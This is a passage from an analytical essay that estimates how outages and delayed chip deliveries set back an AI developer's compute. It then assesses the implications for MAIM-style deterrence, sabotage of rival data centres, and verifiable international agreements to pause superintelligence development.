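|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 850,000 | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 1,316,000 | 75,000 | 316,000 | 925,000 | 3.9 months |
| 6 | 1,732,000 | 0 | 732,000 | 1,000,000 | 6.0 months |
| 12 | 3,000,000 | 0 | 1,268,000 | 1,732,000 | 6.0 months |

If some of the late chips were meant for the restricted site, they belong only in the deliveries column. An analyst who also added them to the outage would subtract them twice. They also don't count as substitutes when they arrive.

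The lag from two disruptions together can differ from the sum of their separate lags. At month three, the outage alone would put the developer 0.6 months behind and the late deliveries alone would put it 3.0 months behind, but together they would put it 3.9 months behind, not 3.6. It is safer to add up the missing chips first and calculate the lag once from the total.

Over the first year, the late deliveries reduce the developer's available compute by 7.85 million H100e-months, about 17 times as much as the outage does. That figure assumes that every later delivery also comes two quarters late. If the chips were in storage instead and the developer installed all of them at month six, the loss would be about 2.0 million H100e-months and the lag would disappear. An announcement that deliveries have slipped by two quarters could describe either case.

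### Protecting customers or protecting research

If the developer protects its customers from the outage, research loses all 150,000 missing H100e, which is a quarter of its compute at first. If the developer takes them all from experiments, the training run finishes on time, but experiments lose a third of their compute on the first day and an average of a sixth over the six months. If it takes them from the training run instead, the run starts with almost nothing, gains 25,000 H100e a month as power returns, and finishes at month six, three months late. Pausing the run until all 150,000 are back would make it six months late.

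If the developer protects research, the training run and experiments stay on schedule, but serving capacity falls from 400,000 to 250,000 H100e. If the serving fleet had been 70% busy, the same requests would need 112% of the remaining capacity. The developer would have to turn away or postpone at least 11% of the work to stay within capacity, or 37.5% to return to a 70% load. With steady demand, the load would drop below 100% after about five weeks.

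Whether the developer protects research or customers makes little difference to the lag. Under the simple equations from the estimate of lost experiments (λ and β both 1), after a year it is 4.5 months behind in effective compute if it protected research, and 4.7 months behind if it cut experiments to protect customers. Nearly all of the lag comes from the late deliveries, and in both cases it keeps rising towards six months.

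Growing demand makes the choice much harder. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that if Anthropic's chips and data centres arrive late, the company can't meet demand and its revenue falls short. If the invented developer's demand tripled every year, as its compute was meant to, its original serving fleet would be full just before month four even without the grid restriction. Meeting demand at month six would take 693,000 H100e. That would leave 307,000 for research instead of the planned 1.04 million, putting research compute 13 months behind plan.

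Protecting customers therefore leaves research compute six months behind if the developer protects the service it already provides, or 13 months behind if it protects the growth it had planned. I expect a real developer to end up in between, and to ration its heaviest users well before giving up half of its research.

### Low, central and high cases

The low case here is the least harmful. Growth stays at threefold a year in all three.

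| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock before the disruption | 710,000 H100e | 1,000,000 H100e | 1,440,000 H100e |
| Share of compute removed at first | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Share replaced | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Time until all power is back | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Delay to deliveries | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| **Outage loss, H100e-months** | **114,000** | **450,000** | **1.81 million** |
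| **Delivery loss in the first year, H100e-months** | **3.5 million** | **7.85 million** | **14.2 million** |
| **Lag in chips after a year** | **3 months** | **6 months** | **12 months** |

The share of compute removed varies because losing a quarter of the power doesn't necessarily mean losing a quarter of the compute. The share would be about 20% if the affected sites held only H100s and 35% if they held only GB200s. The ranges for substitution and recovery are guesses.

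There is some evidence on delivery delays. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports an estimate from satellite images that major American projects will miss their deadlines by more than three months, which the companies deny. Other delays are longer. Oracle moved some of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. Oracle also told investors to expect a New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, now expect it in 2029 because its gas pipeline is held up.

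### Which uncertainty matters most

Varying one input while holding the others at their central values shows where better information would help. When Epoch AI did this for Anthropic, raising the assumed share of Trainium2 chips from 20% to 80% lowered the estimate of the company's compute by only 15%, so that share was not worth much more research.

| Input and its range | Outage loss, H100e-months | Total loss in the first year, H100e-months | Lag in chips after a year |
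|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, 710,000 to 1.44 million | 320,000 to 648,000 | 5.9 to 12.0 million | 6 months |
| Share removed, 20 to 35% | 360,000 to 630,000 | 8.2 to 8.5 million | 6 months |
| Share replaced, 60 to 20% | 300,000 to 600,000 | 8.1 to 8.4 million | 6 months |
| Recovery, 4 to 9 months | 300,000 to 675,000 | 8.1 to 8.5 million | 6 months |
| Delivery delay, 3 to 12 months | 450,000 | 5.3 to 10.3 million | 3 to 12 months |
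| Growth, 2.5-fold to 4-fold a year | 450,000 | 6.5 to 11.8 million | 6 months |

Which input matters most depends on what the estimate is for. When planning cover for the outage, the recovery time matters slightly more than the other inputs. For estimating the lag a year later, only the delivery delay matters, so further work on the size of the fleet would not help. The starting stock greatly affects how much computation is lost but does not change the lag, because the developer loses the same share of its fleet whatever the fleet's size.

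Every row assumes that the late deliveries stay late, so this method can't test that assumption. It matters more than any input in the table, because if the developer caught up at month six, the lag after a year would be zero whatever the other inputs were.

### When inputs move together

The high case sets every input to the bad end of its range. If each input has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding that value and the inputs are independent, the chance that all four inputs to the outage loss do so is 1 in 160,000. Combining the four ranges as independent errors gives a 90% interval of roughly 220,000 to 910,000 H100e-months, which is much narrower than the range of 114,000 to 1.81 million between the low and high cases.

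But the inputs probably aren't independent. A long power shortage would also affect other developers in the region, who would compete for the same rented compute. If long recoveries always came with poor substitution, the interval would widen to about 180,000 to 1.06 million. The same shortage could also delay new data centres. The chance that the recovery time and the delivery delay both fall in their worst 5% is one in 400 if they are unrelated, but rises to one in 20 if a single cause completely determines both.

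Treating linked inputs as independent can also make a range too wide. The restriction removes a quarter of the developer's power, so the number of chips lost rises with the size of the fleet. An analyst who held the loss at 250,000 H100e while varying the fleet from 710,000 to 1.44 million would calculate a loss of 17% to 35%. The resulting wide range of lags would come entirely from this mistake.

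Sometimes the direction of the link is unclear. Epoch AI treats its estimates of Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs as independent but calls this a simplification. An error about Google's total would make both estimates too high or both too low, but Google might also buy fewer of one because it had more of the other. An analyst can run the estimate once with each direction and report the difference.

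### Common errors and how they show

Counting announced capacity as installed inflates the baseline. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Sightline Climate of capacity due worldwide in 2026, which found that companies had 5 GW under construction and had announced up to 11 GW more without visibly starting work. Knuhtsen and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, reply that two large cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW and that most of the announced projects were never realistic for 2026. They disagree about how much capacity is late, but on either view an announcement is poor evidence of a working data centre. The developer of a New Jersey site for Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that only about 25 MW had power in mid-December. An analyst can detect the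 error if satellite images show that cooling equipment is missing, or if the compute bill is too small for the supposed fleet.

Estimating a data centre's chip count from its power draw can go wrong in two ways. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre's total draw is roughly double the rated power of its chips, so dividing the total by the rated power of one chip gives about twice as many chips as the site holds. The estimate can also be wrong if it assumes the wrong type of chip. The usual sign of such an error is a large disagreement between the power estimate and a chip count from company statements or sales figures.

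It would also be a mistake to treat a limit on peak demand as a continuous outage. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged to reduce its power use during peak demand. If the invented developer lost its 289 MW for only four hours a day, it would lose a sixth as much chip time as in a continuous outage, plus the time needed to stop and restart its jobs.

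If an analyst treats all chips as interchangeable, the estimate may show capacity recovering while service stays slow or a training run fails to restart. This can happen if the replacement chips have too little memory, unsuitable software or poor connections to the other chips.

An estimate that ignores growth during the outage would count the invented developer as recovered while it is still turning customers away. At month six, the developer has its million H100e again, but it had planned to have 1.73 million by then, so it is 42% short.

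Assuming that every chip was in use before the disruption exaggerates the damage if some were idle. If 100,000 of the original million H100e had been idle, the 850,000 left on the first day would be only 50,000 fewer than the developer had been using. A sign of this error would be that training and service suffer much less than the loss of capacity suggests. Before correcting for idle chips, an analyst has to check that the estimate doesn't already count them as substitutes.

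### Checking the estimate afterwards

An estimate that gives only a final lag is almost impossible to check. The analyst should write down the following before the results come in:

- the starting stock and its date, whether power means IT power or facility power, and whether the total includes compute that cloud partners use to serve the developer's models
- the growth expected without the disruption, including ordinary construction delays
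- a range for each input with its probability, and which inputs move together
- the working compute expected at months three, six and twelve
- which new data will settle the matter, and what result would count against the estimate

The second item is the easiest to neglect. According to Axios, more than a quarter of the 110 data-centre projects due in 2025 were late, even without any special disruption. If ordinary problems would have made the invented developer's chips three months late, the disruption caused only half of its six-month lag. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the disruption, so the estimate of it has to be written down before anyone has a reason to adjust it.

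Company accounts can provide some of the new data. Anthropic records its costs "as compute becomes available to us", according to Tom's Hardware, so late deliveries should make its compute bill lower than planned. Expensive short-term rentals could offset the drop, so the analyst also needs a figure for power or chips.

Earlier versions of the estimate are worth keeping. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had 615,000 H100e of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 551,000 to 700,000. Epoch's documentation now gives 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The new median is inside the old interval, but the new upper bound is well above the old one, which suggests that the first interval was too narrow at that end.

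Small revisions don't prove that a forecast is accurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues stress that their forecast of what large cloud companies will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. But a forecast could also stay this stable because the forecaster ignored bad news. Its accuracy depends on how much is running at the end of that year.

A total can also be correct because errors in its inputs cancel out. If the restriction had removed 300,000 H100e and the developer had replaced half of them, 150,000 would still have been missing, as predicted, although both estimated inputs were wrong. The errors might not cancel in the next disruption, so the analyst should check the loss, the substitution and the recovery separately. Even then, one result inside a 90% interval is weak evidence that the interval was right. Over many such estimates,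 about nine results in ten should fall inside their intervals, and if all of them do, the intervals are probably too wide.

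## What the estimates mean for deterrence and for agreements to limit AI

Two kinds of proposal for slowing AI depend on how quickly a country could recover from losing compute. Under deterrence, governments threaten to disable each other's projects to discourage a race to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work). Under an agreement, they limit chips or training and let inspectors check compliance. Fast recovery weakens deterrence much more than it weakens agreements, because a country under attack rebuilds as quickly as it can, while a country that keeps an agreement doesn't try to rebuild.

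### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a country with sole control of a superintelligence might develop weapons that could overcome even nuclear deterrence. In their account, rivals would see such a project as a threat to their survival and disable it before it finished. Since every state would know this, none would bid for dominance.

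Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke a response, to start with mild responses, and to use the pressure to obtain inspections.

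For deterrence to work, a rival has to recognise a dangerous project in time, be able to disable it, and set it back long enough to matter. Proponents point out that the hardware is expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace. A single site is slow to replace, since a new American data centre typically takes 24 months from approval to first operation, but a developer can make up losses across a whole fleet much faster. A developer that triples its compute every year and loses half of it is only two months behind its plan a year later, if its new chips still arrive.

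### Recognising a dangerous project in time

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, and that a country could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks suggests using an "intelligence recursion" as the threshold, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. He and Khoja add that a threshold can be vague and still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them.

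Vagueness probably deters extreme acts, but it works less well against a gradual approach. Claude already writes 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, but people still direct the research. Nobody could identify the day such work became fully autonomous, so a government that waited for certainty might wait too long.

How long a rival could safely wait before responding is also disputed. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis warns that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also suggest that better inspections would let governments set earlier thresholds.

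AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that proponents of deterrence underestimate how hard it is to monitor a rival's compute, chips and data centres. The gaps in public data support this argument. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and satellite images show buildings but not what the chips inside are doing. A developer could switch a data centre from serving customers to automated research without changing anything visible from above.

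Intelligence agencies can see more of AI projects than the public does, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But if deterrence depends on poor security, better protection against theft makes deterrence less stable. A rival that can monitor a project through stolen files may also be able to steal the model.

The proposal is also partly circular. Its supporters want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but as Abecassis points out, a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could rely on espionage at first, but mistakes would be most likely at that stage.

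### Escalation and the cost of giving in

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that, they would ignore China's threat to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger and that an agreed sequence of mild first steps would reduce it. A race would be dangerous even without MAIM, but open threats add occasions for misjudgement, especially while both sides are guessing about thresholds.

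*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why retaliation stabilises a nuclear standoff. A first strike pays only if the prize is larger than:

(cost of the attempt + (1 − chance of success) × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

In an example with invented figures, a strike sets the attacker back 10 units, and retaliation for a failed strike sets it back another 1,000. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 120 units when the chance of success is 90%, or 9,100 units when it is 10%. Secure nuclear arsenals keep the chance of success low, so states can safely wait. The paper argues that waiting is unsafe in an AI race, because the winner would dominate everyone else and the loser could not retaliate.

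That conclusion holds only if the leading country gains total dominance. Wildeford and Delaney think that countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even against a rival with superintelligence. If so, a country that fell behind would have less to fear and less reason to attack, which would weaken MAIM as well.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised a simpler problem. A country that stops its project under threat loses about as much as it would if it continued and were attacked, so it might as well continue. The problem is worse if an attack would only delay the project. Suppose a government expects that continuing would bring a 60% chance of an attack that sets its project back by two years. The average delay from continuing is 1.2 years, compared with five years from complying with a five-year pause. Compliance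 makes sense only if the government also fears a wider war or losing control of its own AI, or values its rival stopping too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a more modest claim than saying that mutual threats would prevent a bid for dominance.

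Wildeford and Delaney also expect a threatened country to disperse or conceal its data centres. Nvidia's test with two distant sites suggests that training could continue after dispersal, though the test used far fewer chips than a leading developer's final run. Building the fibre links for dispersal would take years, and a rival might notice the work and treat it as a warning.

Delaney, one of the two critics, later estimated the probability of each step in the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months.

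That chance should be higher by his own definitions, because he counts China as acting only if its attacks delay American development by at least six months. The first two steps therefore already give 42%, whether or not the United States backs down. The 25% is better read as the chance that attacks happen and lead to a settlement. Neither figure covers the case in which the threat alone works, which is the aim of deterrence. All three inputs are personal judgments.

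### How long the delay might last

A model posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 estimates how much the destruction of compute would delay superintelligence. It sets a target for the effective compute that superintelligence needs, forecasts how much compute the United States and China will have, and uses a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to link compute to better algorithms. It then removes part of a country's compute and calculates how much later that country reaches the target. The scenarios vary the size of the loss, whether it continues, and what the government does with the remaining chips.

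The estimated delays range from roughly one to five years, with no scenario giving more than three years for action in the last year before superintelligence. The longest delays come from losses earlier in development, when a country still has most of its progress ahead of it. But governments also have the least evidence of danger at that stage and would find it hardest to justify an attack.

The lag formula gives delays of a similar size. At threefold yearly growth, losing 90% of a fleet immediately sets a developer back 25 months, but the gap shrinks quickly if new chips keep arriving. Both calculations depend on rapid growth in compute, so they aren't independent evidence, but their agreement suggests that the model's result doesn't come from an obscure part of its design.

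The model is strong evidence against using attacks to maintain a permanent stalemate. It is weaker evidence against MAIM as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, because they want only a few years to negotiate. But an attack would undermine negotiation during those years. The model's author expects the attacked country to move its AI work into protected facilities under military control and to resist any monitoring its attacker demanded.

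### Giving the surviving compute to one developer

A government could offset much of the delay by reassigning the surviving chips. In the model, the government gives the leading developer 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of all later additions, and the developer uses all of it for research. Before the loss, the developer used 37% of its compute to serve customers.

An example shows why reassigning compute has such a large effect. Suppose the leading developer uses 20% of its country's compute and devotes 63% of that to research, which is 12.6% of the national total. (OpenAI used roughly 15 to 20% of the working American total at the end of 2025, if nearly all its chips were in the United States.) If the country then loses half of its compute and the government assigns 90% of the rest to the developer's research, the developer has 45% of the former national total for research,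 or 3.6 times what it had before. The country would have to lose more than 86% of its compute before the developer had less for research than it started with.

In the model, a limited attack could therefore speed up the leading project instead of delaying it. The calculation assumes that the developer can use every reassigned chip. It couldn't at first, because the chips would come from several manufacturers, sit in scattered buildings and need different software. But even if only a third of the reassigned compute were useful, the developer in the example would have 15% of the former national total, slightly more than before the loss.

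Rival developers would lose their research as a result, and banks, hospitals and other businesses would lose AI services they rely on. The leading developer would no longer serve customers and would lose that revenue, so the government would have to fund the work.

The reassignment also counts as an offset only if the government wouldn't have done it anyway. A state that believed superintelligence was a year away might concentrate its compute even if it weren't attacked. In that case the concentrated project would be the baseline, and an attack would delay it by more than the model's comparison suggests.

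### What could make the delay longer or shorter

The model's compute forecast puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 14%, in line with ChinaTalk's count. The share falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that controls on imports, smuggling and rentals will have some effect. The 9% figure may be too low if the Chinese government lets in the American chips that the US government has already approved. However, the length of a delay depends more on how fast compute grows than on either country's share. Lost chips take longer to replace when compute grows slowly, so a slowdown in chip production would lengthen delays.

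The link between compute and algorithms is less certain. In the model, new algorithms come mainly from chips, because researchers need them for experiments and increasingly for running AI assistants. If good ideas need little compute, as half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue did, research would continue with fewer chips and the delay would be shorter. The model also includes the assumption that AI will speed up its own development as superintelligence approaches. Without that acceleration, a developer would take longer to make up for lost chips, but rivals would have less reason to fear a sudden lead.

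The baseline assumes that the attacked government pays whatever is needed to stay on schedule. A rich country could probably afford this. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, replacing 5 GW would cost about $190 billion, less than Amazon plans to invest in 2026. Buying the chips would be harder, because memory and packaging were already in short supply that year and extra money cannot quickly increase their production. If private investors pulled out and the government did not replace their funding, the loss of computing capacity could become permanent.

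The model covers only compute, so it leaves out staff, wider financial damage and the war's other effects. Engineers might leave or be unable to reach a site. Eight months after the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, neither region was back to normal, even though Amazon had money, equipment and staff elsewhere. A war between the United States and China would also disrupt shipping, electricity and trade on a far larger scale. Leaving out these factors mostly makes the estimated delay too short. The range of one to five years therefore best describes the effect of losing chips in a country that otherwise keeps functioning.

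### What consent and inspection change

Some proposals would slow AI development through international agreements. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Agreements Have a Clock* outlines the project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a delay that could last decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely.

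Attacks on compute have only a temporary effect mainly because the target rushes to replace what it lost. A country that keeps an agreement to limit compute doesn't do this, so the limit lasts as long as both sides want it to. An agreement also leaves the country's engineers, power supply and relations with its rival intact, which makes the time gained more useful for safety research.

Unlike satellites, inspectors can also count the chips in a building, compare the count with sales records and check which jobs are running. Their total would be far more precise than any outside estimate. But the inspectors would learn things that a government wants to keep secret, such as how its military uses AI. Gan's model of agreements counts only the resources used for monitoring and leaves out this security risk, which could stop a government from signing.

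A limit on national compute alone could be nearly useless, because the government could reassign the remaining compute, as it could after an attack. In the example above, if a treaty halved a country's compute and the government gave nearly all of the rest to one developer, that developer's research could still grow 3.6-fold. The treaty would also have to limit how much compute one project may use. A cap on final training runs wouldn't be enough, since most research compute goes to other work.

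Any fixed cap on training also weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year, after two years a training run at the cap achieves as much as a run nine times larger would have at the start. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. Limiting experiments would slow this improvement, so the cap might not need to fall that fast, but nobody knows the right rate in advance.

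Abecassis prefers to set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. Inspectors can measure these more easily than they can judge whether AI research has become autonomous. But such a limit would also hold back harmless uses of AI, and governments would have to accept it long before they had proof of danger.

### Why critics doubt that rivals would agree

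The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. NIPP (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, unlike a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It says countries compete over the inputs to AI: compute, chip factories and talent. It also argues that slowing everyone else down benefits China, which is behind.

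The first objection is partly right. Inspectors can't count algorithms or talent, and one data centre can serve hospitals and train a dangerous model on the same day. But compute and chip factories, which are also on NIPP's list, are among the easiest parts of AI to count. The second objection, that China would catch up, applies mainly to a limit that binds only one side or that China could evade. If both sides kept to a limit, it would also stop China from catching up.

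*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. The paper then uses game theory to argue that a mutual moratorium could serve each country's own interests if its leaders thought that losing control of a superintelligence would be harmful enough. Neither country would then have to trust the other's goodwill, but each would still have to be able to detect cheating.

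Other analysts doubt that the race has a decisive finish. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It says the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three months, even as the United States tightened chip controls. Restricted American chips may account for some of the Chinese models' quality, so the narrowing gap isn't good evidence that compute doesn't matter. If the gap stays small, neither country has much reason to attack the other's data centres, though both may still want an agreement because they fear losing control of AI.

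Some RAND researchers propose reducing the danger of an AI race instead of threatening to stop it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, concentrate on making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to change the pace of AI development. Backup sites, flexible software and spare parts would improve resilience, but they would also make MAIM less credible, since a threat to disable a project is weaker if the project can recover quickly.

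### Chips that already exist

A ban on new chips would leave existing ones working. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and chips can stay useful for years, as the demand for six-year-old A100s shows. If inspectors failed to account for 1% of that total, they would miss 200,000 H100e, at least twice the number of chips that trained GPT-4.5. If someone could gather these chips in well-connected data centres and run them at 35% of their peak speed, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks using 8-bit arithmetic, or about twelve weeks using 16-bit.

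China's stock of chips would be especially hard to declare and check. The high end of ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips is about seven times the low end, so even an honest government might not know how many chips its companies held. Chinese companies would also have to report purchases that broke American law, and might refuse without an amnesty. If Chinese companies rent chips abroad, both China and the host country might count them, or neither might.

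Recording chip sales as they happen is much easier than reconstructing past ones. If compute keeps growing quickly, an agreement that soon starts tracking new chips will cover most of the world's compute within a few years. If total compute tripled every year, chips installed before tracking began would make up a ninth of the total after two years. An early register of chips would therefore be useful even if governments didn't agree on a limit until much later. It would be less useful if the limit took effect at the same time as the register, because older, poorly counted chips would then still make up most of the total.

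### How an agreement weakens and what happens when it ends

If an agreement stops large training runs but chip stocks keep growing, a country that later breaks it will have more compute than at the start and need less time to reach the level at which AI development stopped. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months at the beginning of the pause. Both countries can justify the cost of monitoring only while that time is above 6.89 months, which is until month 18.9.

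| Terms of the pause in Gan's example | Month until which both sides gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs twice as much | the agreement fails from the start |
| Basic case | 18.9 |
| Both sides also commit to safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, longer than any of these cases allows, so it would need even better terms. The estimates in months depend on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they are not a forecast. The more reliable finding is that the time to respond to cheating gets shorter if compute grows during a pause. Limiting new chips would remove that cause, but governments and companies would have to give up much more.

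In the example, an agreement would also be harder to keep if the countries had more equal amounts of compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Export controls might therefore make a later agreement easier to enforce by keeping China's compute lower, but they might also make China less willing to sign one that locked in its disadvantage.

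What happens when an agreement ends depends on what it limited. The table is for a country that starts with 1 million H100e, would otherwise triple its compute every year, and complies with the limit for two years.

| What the limit stops | Compute after two years | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 9 million H100e working | developers can start much larger runs at once |
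| Installing new chips, while factories keep producing | 1 million working, 8 million in storage | compute catches up as fast as buildings and power allow |
| Making new chips, with growth resuming where it stopped | 1 million working | compute stays two years behind its old path |

Training compute could jump suddenly when either of the first two limits ended, because developers would have far more compute than they had ever used for training and each would have reason to act before its rivals. The parties could reduce that risk by raising the permitted amount in stages and keeping the inspectors in place after the pause. A limit on production would avoid the jump, but it would cost chipmakers the most, and some of their factories might close during two years without orders.

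Ferguson (2026), writing in June, saw little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI between the United States and China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a smaller first step, in which the United States would use its AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Neither country would have to accept a limit yet, but the preparation would help them put one in place sooner if both later wanted one.
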